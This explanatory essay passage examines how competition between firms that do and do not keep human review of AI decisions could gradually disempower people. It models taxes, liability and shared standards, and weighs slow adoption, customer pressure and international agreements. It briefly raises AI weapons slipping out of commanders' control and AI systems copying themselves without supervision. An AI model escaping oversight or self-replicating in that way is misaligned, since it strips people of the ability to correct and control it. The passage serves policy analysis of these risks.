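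### How one loss can lead to another

Suppose a delivery company replaces its drivers with AI. The government collects less income tax from drivers and more tax from the company, so it has more reason to listen to the company. The company uses its influence to weaken the rules on automation, and pays for advertising that makes automation popular. More firms then replace their staff, and the government depends even more on these firms. Kulveit and colleagues note that the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes.

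Using one institution to repair another can just move the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend less on employers but more on the state, at a time when the state needs them less. If the state protects culture by controlling what AI may tell people, it gains power over what they think.

Cultural losses may be the hardest to notice. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that economic and political losses are at least recognisable, while someone whose values have slowly changed may feel only that she wants different things. But this is true of every cultural change, including those that people are glad of, so a government would need a way to tell manipulation from persuasion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, points out that this drift could happen even if people keep their jobs. Teams of people and AI could outcompete people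 who work alone, while the values in the teams' work move away from those that people would have expressed by themselves.

The links between institutions can also work in people's favour. Drivers who lose their jobs can still vote, and a government can limit automation before it depends on the company. Kulveit and colleagues describe these links as neutral towards human values, so on their account people can't count on protection but won't necessarily lose.

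*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for explaining too little of the social mechanisms they rely on and for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. By this standard, a country that keeps enough trained people to run its power stations without AI is safer than one that doesn't, even if both normally leave the work to AI. But such skills could disappear early. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs once they think AI will take them.

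### What a tax, a liability rule or a shared standard can do

A government could reduce the advantage of the firm without review in several ways. It could tax a quarter of that firm's profits, which would cut its growth from 8 to 6 percent, or from 25 to 18.75 percent in the faster case. If the lack of review causes damage worth 4 percent of the firm's size each year, the government could make the firm pay for that damage. It could also set a shared standard that requires both firms to use review.

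| Rule | Time until the firm without review is twice as large (8% growth) | The same (25% growth) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 years | 4.0 years |
| Tax on a quarter of its profits | 73 years | 5.6 years |
| Liability for the damage | Never, because the firm with review grows faster | 4.9 years |
| Review required of both | Never, because the firms stay equal | Never, because the firms stay equal |

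The same tax causes a delay of almost 50 years in the slower case and less than two in the faster one. To remove the advantage completely, it would have to take 37.5 percent of profits in the slower case and 80 percent in the faster one. The tax would also make the government's income depend on firms that work without people, which is part of what Kulveit and colleagues warn about. *Position* urges governments to pass its tax early, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens.

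Liability is better targeted, because a firm pays only if its lack of review hurts someone. But nobody can sue a company for people's general loss of influence.

The shared standard removes the advantage but slows growth. After 25 years, each firm is about half as large as it would have been at 8 percent. In the faster case, each is less than a fifth as large after ten years. A foreign firm that ignores the standard would overtake both. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect taxes and oversight rules to be mostly stopgaps, and think they will need international coordination to work. They also note that the more value is lost under a rule, the more firms gain by getting round it.

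Better review tools would avoid much of this. If they let people check decisions while slowing the firm's growth by one percentage point instead of three, a firm without review would need about 75 years to become twice as large as one with it, and the government wouldn't have to enforce anything.

### Customers and slow change

Customers can also remove the advantage by avoiding firms they don't trust. In the slower case, the firm without review loses its lead if distrust lowers its growth by three percentage points. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which compete partly on their safety records. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

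This is good evidence that competition can make a dangerous technology safer, but much of the improvement came from laws on safety and liability. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and even its developers don't fully understand it. And while passengers care about crashes, they may not care whether the airline's managers still understand the decisions its AI makes, as long as the flights are cheap and safe.

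Another reply is that society will change slowly even if AI improves quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they also consider transformative.

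If they are right, the slower case of the two firms is more realistic, because a firm can't grow by 25 percent a year while it waits for permits, buildings and customers. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers by leading AI agents. But progress on checkable tasks may be enough for rapid change in some places. METR found that AI had probably caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

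Slow adoption gives people more time to respond, but the firm without review still pulls ahead. Kapoor and colleagues want some obstacles removed. They would like faster drug testing and criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. But some delays exist because a person has to approve something, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, such approvals help keep people in charge. Reformers would need to separate the approvals that only waste time from those that give people a real chance to refuse.

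### Welcoming, shaping or restraining the process

Some people, including Land, would welcome a future that belongs to machines. Hendrycks quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's account of Google's co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly saw digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution and thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people didn't try to stop it. People who hold this view assume that whatever wins is good, but selection doesn't guarantee that. A polluting dye works, for example, can drive out a clean one. Hendrycks adds that AI systems in unlimited competition could get stuck in arms races that harm them too. People who hold this view also assume there is a reason to hurry. Hendrycks replies that, even by their cosmic standards, each year of delay would mean losing at most a few galaxies, while a mistake could mean losing the whole future.

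A milder version of this view is that the process is welcome because it will make people rich. That depends on people keeping a claim on the wealth after firms stop needing their work.

Some people want to keep the competition but use rules to change what it rewards. Kapoor and colleagues favour this, along with reforming institutions and making society better able to withstand failures and misuse. This approach assumes that customers and regulators can recognise the traits that matter, that lawmakers can change the rules as fast as firms find ways round them, and that governments won't come to depend on the firms they regulate. These assumptions are fairly plausible if working without people gives a firm an advantage of three percentage points a year, but much less plausible if the advantage is 20 points.

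Restraint by agreement makes more sense when the advantage is large. Hendrycks gives the example of a war in which commanders see a 10 percent risk of losing control of AI weapons, but expect certain defeat if only the enemy uses them. Both sides may accept the risk, although both would be better off if neither did. As in the models of AI races, an agreement could help only if each side can check what the other is doing. Nearly all the important competitors would have to join and give up some benefits, perhaps including new medicines.

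Somebody also has to enforce the agreement. Alexander hoped for a superintelligence with human values that would be powerful enough to end destructive competition, but people would then have to trust a single AI with everything. A narrower agreement would need a less powerful enforcer. For example, countries could agree not to let AI systems copy themselves without supervision. They would probably give up little growth, so they would have less reason to cheat.
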